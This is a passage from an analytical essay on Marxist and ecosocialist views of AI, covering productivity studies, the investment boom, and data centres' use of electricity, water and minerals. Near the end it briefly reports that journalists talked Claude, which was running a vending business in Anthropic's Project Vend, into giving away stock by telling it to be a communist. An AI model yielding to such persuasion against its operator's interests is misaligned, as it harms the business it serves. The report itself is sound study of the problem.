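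The inference confuses a company's goals with those of its product. A company may build a chatbot to make money, but its engineers train the chatbot to predict text and complete tasks well, not to raise national income. Growth more plausibly affects AI through competition, because a company that spends another six months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. O'Neill and colleagues also make this point, which is the stronger part of their case. A public laboratory in a post-growth economy would face less competitive pressure, but it could still give its system the wrong goal.

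Their main proposal is satisficing, which means meeting several needs sufficiently instead of maximising one thing. They would measure this with the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks minimum levels of things like health and education, and its outer ring marks ecological ceilings. A gain in one area cannot make up for a failure in another, so better health care would not excuse mass unemployment. O'Neill and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves health and education and relieves pressure on land, but worsens employment, equality, climate change and water use. That outcome would be unacceptable under the Doughnut, though a planner who only wanted growth might accept it.

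They contrast this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. But Bostrom also pointed out that a limited goal can be dangerous. An AI that had to make exactly a million paperclips might keep seizing resources to become more certain that it had counted correctly.

O'Neill and colleagues also want caps on the energy or computing power that AI may use. Suppose a new chip halves the electricity needed for each answer, and people respond by asking three times as many questions. Total electricity use would rise by half, whereas a cap at the old level would limit them to twice as many questions. A cap in only one country might drive data centres abroad, which is one reason O'Neill and colleagues want to govern AI as a global commons. They would turn the leading laboratories into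 non-profit bodies or create an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. They also want developers to prioritise tools that people direct over agents that act by themselves.

They prefer guaranteed jobs, for instance in care or environmental repair, to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. To see which jobs are at risk, they compared 417 occupations. The most automatable jobs tended to be the least satisfying on estimates from 2013, but this pattern weakened or reversed on estimates from 2023. However, the older estimates measure whether machines could do a job, while the newer ones measure how far language models could speed up its tasks, so a teacher can score high on the newer measure and still be in no danger of dismissal.

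O'Neill and colleagues favour co-operatives, but Cohen thought that worker-owned firms in a market would share the bias towards output. They come closer to Marxism at the end of the paper, where they suggest that AGI could overcome the computational difficulty of planning an economy and support "a new form of democratic socialism". They are more hopeful about AGI than Tanuro or Foster. In their proposal, AI would work out the options and citizens would vote on them, but whoever controlled the AI would choose which options citizens saw. O'Neill and colleagues also don't identify a group with the power to win reforms on this scale.

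### Points of disagreement

All these critics think the present economic system makes AI worse, but they differ about how much harm would remain without it.

| Author | What is wrong with AI | Would socialism cure it? | Should any AI remain? | View of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanuro | It deskills and controls people and damages nature | Only partly, since production must also shrink | Yes, for particular fields such as health | An imperialist power |
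| Foster | A few companies own it and open a new metabolic rift | Yes, if technology and ownership change together | Yes, under social control | Hopeful about its regulation, with reservations |
| Pröbsting | Private property has made it destructive | Implied but not argued | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Li | Competition pushes computing past ecological limits | Only with a limit on total computing | Yes, enough for social needs | Chinese companies take part in the same race |
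| Kwet | American companies exploit poor countries | Only with degrowth and shared technology | Yes, with data in common ownership | A much weaker power abroad than the US |
| O'Neill and colleagues | An economy devoted to growth builds it | They propose a post-growth economy, perhaps a socialist one | Yes, tools before agents | Not discussed |

Ecosocialists who specify which AI should remain use different tests, and these can conflict. O'Neill and colleagues might count a huge general chatbot as a tool if it only answers questions, but Tanuro would reject it because it is not made for a particular field. Tanuro would accept a small program that runs a wind farm by itself, but O'Neill and colleagues might object that it acts without human direction. Li's standard could allow either, as long as total computing stayed within ecological limits.

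## Is AI expanding the productive forces?

Marxists who welcome AI assume that it greatly increases what people can produce. This assumption was the third step in the inference from Cohen's theory. Many ecosocialists doubt that AI has this effect. Tanuro, in his theses published on Links, says that AI "is not intelligent and cannot be" and expects it to add little to growth. Saito thinks productivity in the rich countries is growing slowly despite new technology, and Foster calls the investment boom a bubble.

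These doubts raise separate questions about whether AI systems can do the work, whether total output rises, and who gains. An AI system might do a programmer's job well while the firm sells no more software, because a lack of code was not limiting its sales. Output might also rise a great deal while most workers get nothing from it.

### Where Tanuro's figures come from

Tanuro doesn't name a source for his range of 0.07 to 0.7 per cent a year, but *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) gives figures that match both ends. The lower one is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect tasks worth about 20 per cent of GDP, that firms would find it profitable to use in 23 per cent of those tasks, that it would cut labour costs there by 27 per cent, and that labour accounts for 57 per cent of the value of the work. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 0.7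 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Tanuro's upper figure of 0.7 per cent probably comes from Aghion and Bunel, who used 60, 50 and 40 per cent as the first three inputs to the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year. If so, his units are right, except that he writes "per cent" for percentage points added to the growth rate. But 0.7 per cent is also Acemoglu's total for the whole decade. If Tanuro took the figure from there, he listed one estimate twice and made it ten times too large the second time by treating the total as an annual figure.

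His range is still too narrow. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 is their central estimate, and their highest is 1.24. Their comparison with earlier technologies gives 0.8 points if AI resembles computers and the internet, and 1.3 if it resembles electricity. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) quotes OECD projections of 0.2 to 1.3 points. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a Goldman Sachs projection of just under 1.5.

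The 23 per cent is probably the weakest of Acemoglu's four numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision and describes how often AI was worth buying at the prices of the time. Anyone who uses it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel reach their 50 per cent by assuming that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year.

Tanuro's upper figure of 0.7 points would roughly double labour productivity growth in the G7 countries, which was only 0.6 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023. His argument would be stronger if he said such gains are temporary. American labour productivity growth rose from 1.4 per cent a year to 2.2 per cent between 1996 and 2007, when firms adopted computers and the internet, and then fell to 1.0 per cent.

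Acemoglu remained sceptical in a June 2026 interview with Fortune (2026). He thinks most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks, which make up little of the economy, and that the gains optimists forecast would in effect require AGI. This is a strong objection to anyone who expects abundance from chatbots, but a weaker one to Case, who expects AGI anyway.

### What the systems can do

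Capability tests can show which tasks an AI system completes, but not whether it is intelligent in Tanuro's sense, which requires a body and a society. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest tier is at research level. When Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The differences between the two sets are far too small to explain the change.

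METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. METR later found that it had overstated the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but most of the increase remains after correcting for this. By May 2026, it had too few longer tasks to give more than a lower bound of 16 hours for the newest model it had tested.

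Success half the time is a low standard for a business, which would have to check every result. The tasks are also mostly in software and have a clear right answer, so Acemoglu's complaint applies to them too. But it is no longer reasonable to say these systems only do trivial work. The magazine n+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall", and so far that prediction has been wrong.

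### Whether more output follows

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else, so if AI raises output anywhere, it should do so in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check and merge. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and logs of who used AI and when.

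The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among others at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was an increase of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent increase could have been due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods mistake gains that grow as people use AI more for changes that would have happened over time anyway. But because developers chose when to start using AI, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

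The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the extra pull requests were not just the same work split into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo changes more often, though this measure misses slower damage such as code that nobody understands. The company had given its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

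Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked developers' work from writing code through to releasing software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers using the full range of AI tools saved 180 per cent more batches of changes, worked on 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more finished versions.

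Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the steps that people still carry out. If a team's reviewers can check thirty changes a day, the team can't ship more than thirty, however fast its programmers write. They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but their total use did not, and a growing share of them had almost no users. Marx wrote in *Capital* that labour spent on a useless thing does not count as labour and creates no value. A productivist who follows him cannot count lines of code as growth of the productive forces.

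In a randomised trial in early 2025, AI made experienced open-source programmers 19 per cent slower. The later studies are not randomised, so they don't strictly refute that result, but they cover much better tools and far more people. They make it hard to argue that AI adds nothing to what programmers produce. They don't show that AI adds to output in the rest of the economy, and Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

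National statistics can't fill this gap yet. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that US labour productivity grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release than between 2015 and 2019. That happens to equal Tanuro's upper figure, but the pandemic recovery and changes in which people had jobs could also explain it.

### Who gains

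The company that He and colleagues studied aimed to double its pull requests rather than halve the working week. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. These findings come from one company with an explicit target, but they are what we would expect from Cohen's argument about the bias towards output. They also give some support to Tanuro's claim that AI makes work more intense. He and colleagues do not report whether anyone's pay rose.

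AI's effect on company profits looks less impressive than its effect on programmers' output. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had contributed to their company's operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. Meanwhile, FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports from the same survey that 40 per cent of large companies were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of smaller companies doing so stayed at 22 per cent.

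Productivity can rise while profits stay flat. In Marx's account, the first firm to use a better machine makes an extra profit, which disappears once its competitors have the machine too and prices fall, so customers gain. The companies that sell AI may also take a share of the gain. In He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. This counts against Case's forecast of near-zero costs, although cheaper models could reverse the increase.

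Employers can also gain at workers' expense without producing more. In the podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant draws on interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted. He sees a power struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers. A manager who persuades an illustrator that AI could replace her may get her to accept a lower fee, even if AI could not do her job. Merchant's interviews can show that this happens but not how common it is, because he sought out people whom AI had harmed.

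### The bubble argument

Tanuro calls AI a bubble of fictitious capital. Marx used this term for financial claims on future profits, such as shares, whose prices can rise even when production does not. In Tanuro's view, investors have more money than they can profitably invest and have put it into a technology that costs too much and disappoints its users. He expects a financial crisis that will push capital towards arms production.

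New Left Review's *After AI* makes the case in more detail. AI companies used to fund growth from profits and share sales but now borrow heavily, and some of the money they raise goes back to the companies that provided it. The chip maker Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Meta arranged for a separate company to own its $30 billion data centre in Louisiana, so that bondholders provide most of the money and bear much of the risk. According to JP Morgan, AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year indefinitely to earn 10 per cent on what they are expected to invest.

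That sum is about 0.55 per cent of world GDP, and whether it is plausible depends on which productivity forecast is right. If we very roughly extend Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent to the whole world, AI companies would have to collect most of the gain after ten years, which their customers would be unlikely to accept. On Aghion and Bunel's central estimate, the gain would be nearly 7 per cent, and the companies would need only about a twelfth of it. A critic who predicts a crash from low productivity forecasts therefore can't treat that crash as independent evidence that AI is unproductive.

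A crash would show that investors had paid too much, but not that the technology was useless. Many British railway investors lost their money in the late 1840s, but the railways remained. New Left Review counters that almost three-quarters of the investment in data centres goes on IT equipment, mostly chips that firms must replace every few years. Lenders usually expect to refinance data-centre loans after five to seven years, when the chips may be almost worthless. If investment stopped, people might have less computing power than before. But the trained models and the knowledge of how to build them would survive, and technical knowledge is also a productive force.

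The article's claim that the use of AI at work is not soaring and may be slowing is out of date. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies scaling up AI rose from 38 to 44 per cent in a year. The article concedes that AI companies could still profit from modest gains by keeping prices low until their customers cannot do without them.

### Does the left underrate AI?

In early 2026, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left treats AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. He quotes four American magazines, The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which all say in some form that chatbots predict or rearrange words without understanding them. He traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 and holds that a system trained only on text cannot, even in principle,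 learn meaning. Kagan-Kans replies that this is a philosophical position that no improvement in AI could change, and that people who repeat it mistake it for a finding about what AI can do.

Kagan-Kans also sees a contradiction in left-wing critics' claims that bosses are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. Both can be true for a while if managers believe the advertising, but a firm that replaces workers with AI that can't do their jobs should eventually lose business to one that keeps its staff. He compares the critics to conservatives who once dismissed climate change.

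Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls show that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions have blocked data centres, and bills to regulate AI have won majority support in New York, Colorado and California. When actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios using AI against them, much of the public supported them. Merchant attributes a good deal of this to left and liberal criticism, and wonders whether people who call the left ignorant want to change the subject. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy finds Merchant's reply persuasive but mostly sides with the critics.

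Kagan-Kans asks whether the left describes AI correctly, while Merchant asks whether the left persuades people. The evidence favours Kagan-Kans on the first question, at least about the magazines he quotes. Merchant's examples don't contradict him, because a screenwriter has more reason to strike over AI if it can write a usable script. Merchant himself says AI executives helped create the public's worry by announcing that they meant to automate the world's jobs.

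Kagan-Kans's evidence is a selection of quotations, mostly from American writers. He names Bastani as a rare exception, but does not discuss the Chinese Marxists, who have not ignored AI. Tanuro only partly fits Kagan-Kans's description. Like Bender, he defines intelligence in a way that excludes AI, but he also calls AI's mastery of language "a major scientific breakthrough" and expects AI to destroy jobs.

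### What later data could settle

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The dynamo led to further inventions and the microscope improved research, so their effects lasted longer. Tanuro could accept that AI resembles the light bulb and still deny that a new long boom is coming. The hopes of Bastani and Case require AI to be more like the dynamo or the microscope.

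Productivity figures for separate industries would help most to settle the question. If the industries that use AI heavily pulled ahead of the others for five years or more, Tanuro's lower figures would be untenable. A few weak years would prove much less, because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, until factories had rearranged their machines around it. In software, if releases and actual use began to catch up with the amount of code, that would show that people were no longer the bottleneck, which would help output but weaken reviewers' bargaining power.

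Hours and wages matter more to the Marxist dispute than output does. If output per hour rose in firms that use AI, but hours stayed the same and wages fell as a share of income, AI would be expanding the productive forces, as productivists argue, while workers got little from it, as ecosocialists argue.

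## AI's use of electricity, water and minerals

Ecosocialists object to the electricity, water and minerals AI uses, even if it expands the productive forces. They may argue that AI already uses a great deal, that its resource use is growing too fast for climate targets, or, most strongly, that no social order could keep it within ecological limits.

Most figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy. The figures cover data centres, the buildings that house servers. Data centres also store photographs, run websites and process payments, so the totals overstate what AI uses.

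### How much electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Britain uses roughly 300 TWh a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, close to the 945 TWh the agency had projected a year earlier. In November, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* put the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

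| Year | Data centres' electricity use | Share of world electricity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 1.5% | 12% (average of the previous five years) |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 17% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 to 1,000 TWh | about 3% | 14 to 16% (average from 2025) |

The 2025 share is based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, and the 2030 share on the forecast of 33,600 TWh in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. At these rates, data centres' use doubles about every five years. In 2025 the IEA expected growth to slow after 2030, with use reaching about 1,200 TWh in 2035, which implies growth of about 5 per cent a year. It now thinks use after 2030 could be higher.

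AI's share is harder to establish because many data centres also run other software. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The November outlook attributes about three-quarters of all data-centre growth to AI-optimised facilities. If both statements describe the same facilities, they used about 190 TWh in 2025 (0.7 per cent of the world's electricity) and would use about 580 TWh in 2030 (1.7 per cent). This is a rough inference, since the two reports may define AI facilities differently.

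Tanuro's electricity figures are out of date. In thesis 24 of his text on Links, he writes that the world's 8,000 data centres used 460 TWh in 2024, and that between 160 and 590 TWh should be added for 2026 "compared to 2022". These numbers match an IEA report of January 2024, which gave 460 TWh for 2022 and included about 110 TWh for cryptocurrencies. The IEA later gave 460 TWh for 2024 as well, but that figure is the electricity generated to supply data centres, before transmission losses. Tanuro therefore overstates data centres' use in 2024 by about a tenth. The top of his range for 2026, 1,050 TWh, is now out of reach, since another rise of 17 per cent would bring data centres' use to about 570 TWh.

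Data centres are unevenly distributed, so world averages understate their share of electricity use in some countries. In Ireland, they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The IEA expected data centres to account for about a tenth of the growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030, but almost half of the growth in the United States and more than half in Japan.

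Whether a data centre's neighbours pay more for electricity depends on the local grid. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA found no consistent link between data centres and higher prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for it and bills can fall. Where a utility has to build new lines and power stations and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for part of the data centre's supply. A regulator can prevent this by charging the data centre, so this harm depends much more on who sets the rules than on the technology.

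### Gas, coal and carbon

Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* cites projections from the November outlook that by 2030 gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, coal will supply about half in China, and renewables will supply nearly 70 per cent of the electricity for data centres in the European Union. In April 2025 gas's share in the United States was 40 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025), so the United States, the largest market, seems to be getting more dependent on gas.

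The IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity use is expected to double over about the same period, so each unit of electricity would cause around 15 per cent less carbon dioxide than now. The April report projects that emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 per cent of emissions from the world's power stations. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes today, which is less than half a per cent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes that the world emits from energy. Tanuro's statement that data centres' emissions will triple between 2020 and 2035 is consistent with this projection, because they had already risen a good deal by 2025.

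Part of the American demand bypasses the grid. Developers who can't get a connection quickly are planning their own gas plants, and the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts may be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. AI servers can change their load by more than half within a second, so a site that relies on its own gas needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it otherwise would.

Kunkel's New Labor Forum article *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* lists other examples, including three gas-fired plants that the utility Entergy is building in Louisiana for a single Meta data centre. Kunkel worries most that such plants will last well beyond 2050, by which time many governments have promised to reach net-zero emissions. If demand for AI is lower than expected, the plants' owners will still want to run them.

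Kunkel also calculates that the data centres proposed in Virginia would use more energy than the cancelled Keystone XL pipeline would have carried as oil. She starts from 47 gigawatts of contracts under discussion and assumes the sites would run at 80 per cent of capacity. Her arithmetic is right, but the total of about 330 TWh a year is two-thirds of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA says that planned capacity in Northern Virginia is far more than the grid can supply and that not all of it will be built. Plans are therefore a poor guide to emissions, though utilities may build gas plants because of them.

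### Water

Tanuro writes that American data centres consumed 17 billion litres of water in 2023, a figure that greatly understates his own case. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report, the standard source, gives about 66 billion litres, or roughly 17 billion US gallons. Tanuro or his source seems to have mistaken gallons for litres.

Even the corrected figure is small for a whole country. Public water systems in the United States withdrew about 39 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, while data centres' use averaged less than 50 million gallons a day in 2023. The Berkeley report estimated that the power stations supplying them used about twelve times as much water as the data centres used directly. Wind turbines and solar panels need hardly any water, so switching to them would cut most of this indirect use.

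Even if data centres use little water in total, they can strain one town's supply. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to records that the city gave The Oregonian after a legal dispute. Companies can save water by cooling servers without evaporation, usually with chillers, but these take more electricity. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a dry, sunny region, where solar power could supply the electricity. The Atacama, Li's example, is such a region, but the communities there lack the power to insist on it.

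### Minerals

The least credible number in thesis 24 concerns rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. Tanuro says mining the rare earths "necessary for AI" produces 13 billion tonnes of waste a year, and that some studies project more than a hundred times as much by 2050. He gives no source for either figure.

The US Geological Survey estimates that the world produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024. Thirteen billion tonnes of waste would mean more than 30,000 tonnes for each tonne of product, whereas the high figure that campaigners often repeat is 2,000. The projection for 2050 would come to over 1.3 trillion tonnes a year, about twelve times what the United Nations Environment Programme estimates for all the sand, ore, fuel and crops that people extracted in 2024. Somebody probably confused millions with billions, or attributed waste from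 other kinds of mining to rare earths.

Most rare-earth magnets go into products such as electric cars, wind turbines and household electronics, not AI hardware. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would account for about 3 per cent of world demand for rare earths in 2030, and about a tenth of demand for gallium, a metal used in power electronics.

The mining still does serious harm. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness documented how miners in Kachin State, in northern Myanmar, inject chemicals into hillsides to wash out rare earths, which pollutes the streams that villagers use. But an ecosocialist who wants to stop this would have to look first at electric motors and wind turbines, which most ecosocialists want more of. AI's share of electronic waste is also modest so far. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could add a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes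 by 2030, while the world threw away 62 million tonnes in 2022 alone.

AI could still open a metabolic rift at these quantities, because even a small amount of metal is lost if nobody recovers it. But the quantities suggest that electricity is the more urgent problem.

### The Jevons paradox

Engineers keep reducing the energy that each AI task needs, but this may not reduce AI's total energy use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons explained that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made it worthwhile to put engines in many more places.

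If the energy per task halves and people run three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half, which O'Neill and colleagues' cap would prevent. If people run only one and a half times as many tasks, total use falls by a quarter instead of by half, so they lose half of the possible saving. Economists call any such loss a rebound. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which the rebound is larger than the possible saving.

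AI is an imperfect example because the tasks it performs have changed. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. If the tasks had stayed the same, people would have had to run at least fifteen times as many to cause this increase. But generating video, reasoning through a problem at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If efficiency improved tenfold every year, it would take three years to offset a switch to tasks that need a thousand times as much energy. Simple queries use little electricity by comparison. If AI answered every conventional web search in the world with a short text, this would use less than 4 TWh a year.

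This evidence fits the Jevons paradox but doesn't establish it, because the paradox requires that greater efficiency caused the extra use. Efficiency surely caused some of it, as few people would pay for an agent at the prices of three years ago. But the systems also became able to do more, and companies would probably have built data centres to keep up with their rivals even if chips had not improved. No one has measured how much each cause contributed to the growth.

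Data centres also show that efficiency gains can nearly offset growth in computing. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6 per cent. Some of that saving came from moving work out of half-idle company servers into large shared centres, and it can't be repeated. Still, anyone who treated the Jevons paradox as a law would have predicted the wrong result for most of the 2010s.

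A socialist planner would need to know which cause is at work, because a tax on computing would slow the growth if low costs drive it. If competition drives it, as Li argues, companies might pay the tax and keep building, and only a limit on the total would be certain to work.

### Clean power and possible savings

Productivists can fairly reply that about nine-tenths of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030 will come from other sources, including industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles, so stopping all new data centres would leave most of the problem unsolved. AI's share should therefore not be exaggerated, but its small size is a weak reason to exempt AI from limits, because almost any industry looks small next to the whole world economy. Few environmentalists would exempt aviation, for example, although it causes only about 2.5 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions.

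Huber and Phillips's stronger reply is to build enough clean power under public ownership. The European figures suggest that the same servers can run with far lower carbon emissions. AI companies have also brought money to the clean power industry. They signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by April 2026, though hardly any such reactors exist yet.

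Kunkel answers that clean power used by new data centres can't replace the coal and gas that people already burn, so society would "make a huge effort to remain in the same place". She assumes that AI doesn't increase the amount of clean power that gets built. For the next few years she is mostly right, since transformers and grid connections are scarce and transmission lines take much longer to build than solar farms. Over twenty years, the supply of clean power could grow a great deal. Public ownership would help in the meantime, mainly because a public utility could decide who gets the clean power first and might supply heat pumps before chatbots. It wouldn't remove every obstacle. Kunkel notes that 72 of Indiana's 92 counties have banned or suspended renewable energy projects because of concerns about land use.

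The boldest reply is that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA thinks that well-documented uses, such as adjusting industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. This is about 3,600 TWh, three times the 1,200 TWh that the agency had projected data centres would use that year. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that existing applications would cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if they spread widely. Nicholas Stern and colleagues, also in 2025, estimated a cut of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, meat and dairy, and road vehicles. Both estimates are several times the 350 million tonnes that data centres may emit.

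These are estimates of what could happen, not forecasts. Stern and colleagues assume that AI speeds up the adoption of products such as plant-based protein, which also depends on what people like to eat. The IEA's figures depend on energy companies adopting tools that many are not adopting because they lack skills and data. Only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption falls under open data policies. Oil companies also use AI, and a full account would subtract the savings that extra oil and gas cancel out.

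Another weakness is that AI-driven economic growth could roughly cancel out the possible 3 per cent energy saving. In the IEA's own modelling, AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent if it speeds up growth. This clearly illustrates the ecosocialist argument about growth, although the IEA adds that energy policy and technology will have a much larger effect on demand.

The savings also come largely from specialised systems in factories, grids and buildings, while agents and video account for much of the new demand. Tanuro's "specific AIs" could deliver many of the savings without adding that demand. A productivist would have to show that general-purpose AI brings savings of its own, for instance by helping scientists find better batteries. It may well do so, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how large those savings would be.

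### How much of the charge stands

AI's footprint is already large in places like Ireland and The Dalles, but not in the world as a whole. The claim that it is growing is much stronger. Down To Earth's *COP31* reports that demand for oil and gas falls by about 4 per cent a year over the next decade in the IEA's scenario for reaching net zero emissions by 2050. Data centres' emissions, by contrast, are set to rise by 70 per cent by 2030.

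That rise would add about 120 million tonnes a year, or 0.3 per cent of the world's energy emissions. Governments' stated policies already lead to about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, and governments would miss their targets even without AI. Other industries have to cut an extra tonne for every tonne that data centres add. This matters most in the United States, where the Berkeley laboratory expects data centres to use between 6.7 and 12 per cent of electricity by 2028.

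There is little evidence that AI's footprint would be uncontrollable under every social order. The United States and the European Union are both capitalist but will supply their data centres very differently, so policy can make a large difference even without socialism. Public ownership doesn't seem to guarantee a better result. In China, the state owns the grid and most of the large power companies, yet coal will still supply half of the electricity for AI. This supports Tanuro's view that common ownership alone would not be enough.

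No society could indefinitely sustain the present rate of growth in data centres' electricity use. If that use kept rising by 15 per cent a year after 2030, it would exceed 4,000 TWh by 2040, about an eighth of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. Most of that would have to come from power plants that nobody has planned yet. A socialist government would have to be willing to limit computing, which would be hard if rival states were using computing to gain an advantage over it.

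## Could a socialist society take over AI as capitalism built it?

A socialist government willing to limit computing would still have to decide what to do with the AI it inherited. If technological neutrality holds, the government could keep the systems and change only what they are used for. Otherwise, it would have to redesign or abandon some of them.

### The same program for a hospital and a warehouse

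The best argument for a takeover is that many programs work the same way whatever their owner wants. Linear programming, for example, allocates resources to maximise a quantity the user chooses, within limits the user sets. Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of nurses' time, an operation takes ten hours and a home visit takes two. If a private owner earns £2,000 from each operation and £100 from each visit and wants to maximise earnings, the program's solution is ten operations and no visits. A public owner could require at least 20 visits, and the solution would then be six operations and 20 visits.

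This supports Phillips and Rozworski's argument about Walmart. If a large firm already plans its supplies without internal markets, socialists would not have to invent all their planning tools.

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks the tools are harder to separate from the ideology. In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, he calls the mathematics of optimisation and the economics behind free-market policy a single phenomenon, which also gave rise to machine learning. He traces both to American researchers of the 1940s, including George Dantzig, who developed linear programming for the US Air Force. But the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already worked out the method in 1939 while helping a plywood trust in Leningrad. Since it arose independently under Soviet planning, it can hardly be capitalist by nature.

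A society can't choose its aims by optimisation, though. Weatherby quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off". A program can list every possible combination of operations and visits, but somebody has to decide how many visits an operation is worth.

Language models could let citizens make requests to a planning system in ordinary words, but people might also talk the system into favours, so that goods could go to those who are persuasive rather than those in need. Weatherby describes Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine business. In one trial at the Wall Street Journal, journalists repeatedly told Claude to be a communist, and it gave away stock.

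### When the design favours the owner

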